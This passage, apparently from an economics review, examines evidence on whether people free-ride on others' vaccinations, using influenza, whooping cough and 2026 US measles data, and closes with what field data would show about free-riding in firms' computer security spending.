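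White values the benefit of each vaccination at $63 or more in lives saved and $87 in work absences avoided. Even the minimum total of $150 is far more than the $22 cost in time and travel that Shim and colleagues assumed, and probably more than the full cost including the vaccine. This suggests that too few Americans get vaccinated against influenza. White's method should also underestimate the benefit, because a badly matched vaccine still gives some protection. But when he used only the seasons before 2008, the estimated effect on deaths was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

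The benefit also depends on who gets vaccinated, as it does in the network models. White studied California rules that required health workers to get the influenza vaccine. The rules raised coverage among hospital workers by 10 percentage points, from 74%. In seasons when the vaccine matched the circulating strains well, influenza diagnoses among hospital inpatients fell by 20%. The effect was twice as large for infections that patients caught in the hospital. Most of the rules also covered clinics and nursing homes, so vaccinating hospital workers may not account for the whole decline.

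Ward's earlier study of Ontario found a much larger effect. A campaign that raised coverage among non-elderly adults by about 11 percentage points, to 33%, reduced influenza by 92%. Coverage might have crossed the herd-immunity threshold, but White points out that the US has higher coverage than Ontario had and still has an epidemic every year. The Ontario result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the same increase elsewhere.

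### What parents do after an outbreak

These studies show that vaccination helps other people, but they don't show that anyone who refuses a vaccine is relying on other people's vaccination. If parents weigh the risk of disease as Bauch and Earn assume, they should vaccinate more when the disease becomes common. Philipson (1996), in *Private Vaccination and Public Health*, found this pattern in the US between 1984 and 1990, when children got their first measles vaccination at a younger age in states with more measles.

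Philipson argues that this response makes subsidies less effective. A subsidy persuades some parents to vaccinate, which makes the disease rarer and gives other parents less reason to vaccinate. Partial subsidies fall short in Bauch and Earn's model for the same reason.

Oster (2016), in *Does Disease Cause Vaccination?*, tracked whooping cough in American counties over time. A large outbreak reduced the share of unvaccinated children starting kindergarten the next year by 28%, or 1.2 percentage points. Future outbreaks had no effect on current vaccination, as expected if outbreaks caused the change.

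Oster does not interpret this as support for Bauch and Earn's model, although it appears to be. An outbreak in a county did not make another one more likely in later years, so parents weren't responding to a higher future risk. The first few cases also raised vaccination more per case than later ones did. Oster suggests that parents treat the risk as zero until they hear of a case nearby. Vaccination rose more in counties that routinely told the media about outbreaks. According to the abstract of the published version of *Does disease cause vaccination?* (2018), the results best fit people who are "both myopic and irrational".

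That conclusion may be too strong. Oster's data are annual, so a child who caught up on vaccinations during an outbreak appears as vaccinated the following year. That child's parents may have responded sensibly to a danger that was real at the time. Schools and health departments also contact parents during outbreaks, which could increase vaccination by making it easier to get or harder to forget.

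*The Effects of Perceived Disease Risk and Access Costs on Infant Immunization* adds another reason for caution. In this study, whooping cough outbreaks made parents more likely to have babies vaccinated on time, mainly among poorer and less educated families. Vaccination against other diseases also rose, although the outbreaks didn't make those diseases more dangerous. Babies often get several vaccines at one appointment, so parents who came because of whooping cough may have accepted the others too. Oster found no such effect on other vaccines among children starting school.

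### What people do when their neighbours get vaccinated

A more direct test is to check whether people vaccinate less when those around them vaccinate more. This is hard to do well because friends and neighbours often share the same doctors, beliefs and schools, which would make their decisions similar even if they had no influence on each other.

Rao and colleagues (2007), as described by Bodine-Baron and colleagues, dealt with this problem by studying students whose university had assigned them to housing at random. Students were more likely to get an influenza vaccination if others in their social network did. This is the opposite of what we would expect from free-riding alone, and it agrees with the surveys in which people said that high coverage would encourage them to get vaccinated.

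The result measures the combined effect of all the ways students influence each other, so some students may still have been free-riding. A vaccinated friend lowers a student's risk of infection, but may also mention where to get the vaccine or show that it is harmless. For influenza at a large university, a few friends' vaccinations would reduce the risk only a little, so even a weak tendency to copy friends could outweigh free-riding.

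### The American measles outbreaks

Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) gives the official US count as 6,943 confirmed measles cases and 12 deaths by 3 December, compared with 2,289 cases and three deaths in 2025. The 2026 total is already the highest for any year since 1991. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's measles elimination status, which it had held since 2000.

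*Measles Update* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that vaccination coverage among kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, leaving about 280,000 of them at risk. With R0 = 15 and a vaccine that works in 97% of children, herd immunity requires vaccinating about 96% of them, so a modest fall in coverage can matter a great deal.

Gavi's *Game theory explains why reasonable parents make vaccine choices that fuel outbreaks*, an opinion article by two professors, attributes the fall in coverage to free-riding. In Bauch and Earn's model, free-riding keeps coverage below the threshold, but coverage drops only if something else changes. With the same R0 and vaccine, the model produces the two coverage figures only if r, the burden of vaccination relative to that of infection, rose from about 0.13 to 0.35. Growing fear of the vaccine or greater difficulty in getting it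 could have caused this rise. Parents may also have worried less about measles the longer it was absent, which would be closer to free-riding.

The article also mentions a Texas county where coverage fell from 96% to 81% in five years. A free-rider should become more willing to vaccinate as coverage falls that far, because an unvaccinated child would have about a 69% lifetime chance of catching measles if it were always circulating there. Parents could still have been free-riding if they counted on measles never reaching the county, but shared beliefs or copying seem at least as likely to explain the drop. The article suggests that parents copy each other when they skip the vaccine. An explanation that allows for both copying and free-riding can fit almost any pattern of coverage.

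The national figures may also help explain why so many parents still vaccinate. If there are about 280,000 unprotected children in each year of age, the US has roughly 5 million under 18. Even if all the cases in 2026 were among them, an average unprotected child had only about a 1 in 700 chance of catching measles, though the risk was much higher near an outbreak. About 1 in 580 confirmed cases was fatal, so such a child's risk of dying was around 1 in 400,000. That is still much higher than the 1 in 10 million chance that De Donder and colleagues give for the vaccine's most severe side effect. A well-informed parent who cared only about their own child could therefore prefer the vaccine, unless the time and discomfort of vaccination mattered more to them than this small risk.

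The outbreaks could eventually provide a better test, but the children in the 2025–26 figures started school before most of the 2026 cases occurred. If coverage now recovers fastest in the places with the most measles, parents are responding to the danger, as they did in Philipson's and Oster's studies. Researchers would still need to separate the parents who had been relying on others to vaccinate from those who had never thought measles was a threat.

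### What field data on computer security would need to show

Kunreuther and Heal assume that infections spread easily between computers on a network but don't measure how often this happens. The later simulations used real links between networks from a map of the Internet, but the researchers chose the costs and losses themselves. These results therefore show what could happen, not how much firms actually underinvest.

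Records of where infections came from would be a good start. In the earlier example with ten unprotected computers, 69% suffer a loss, and about 71% of those losses come from another computer in the group. If each computer could infect only one other, as with a suitcase bomb, that share would be 28%. Firms' records could show which case is closer to reality, although many firms might not know how an attacker got in or might prefer not to say.

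To find out whether firms free-ride, researchers would also need to see what a firm does when its business partners improve their security. Simply comparing the firm's spending with its partners' would be misleading, because a new virus may lead all of them to spend more at once. A better test would use a law that applied to a firm's partners but not to the firm. If the partners' infections fell, researchers could use the firm's own infection rate to measure how much of the benefit reached it. If the firm then cut its security spending, that would suggest free-riding, while an increase would suggest that the firms' choices are complements, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model.
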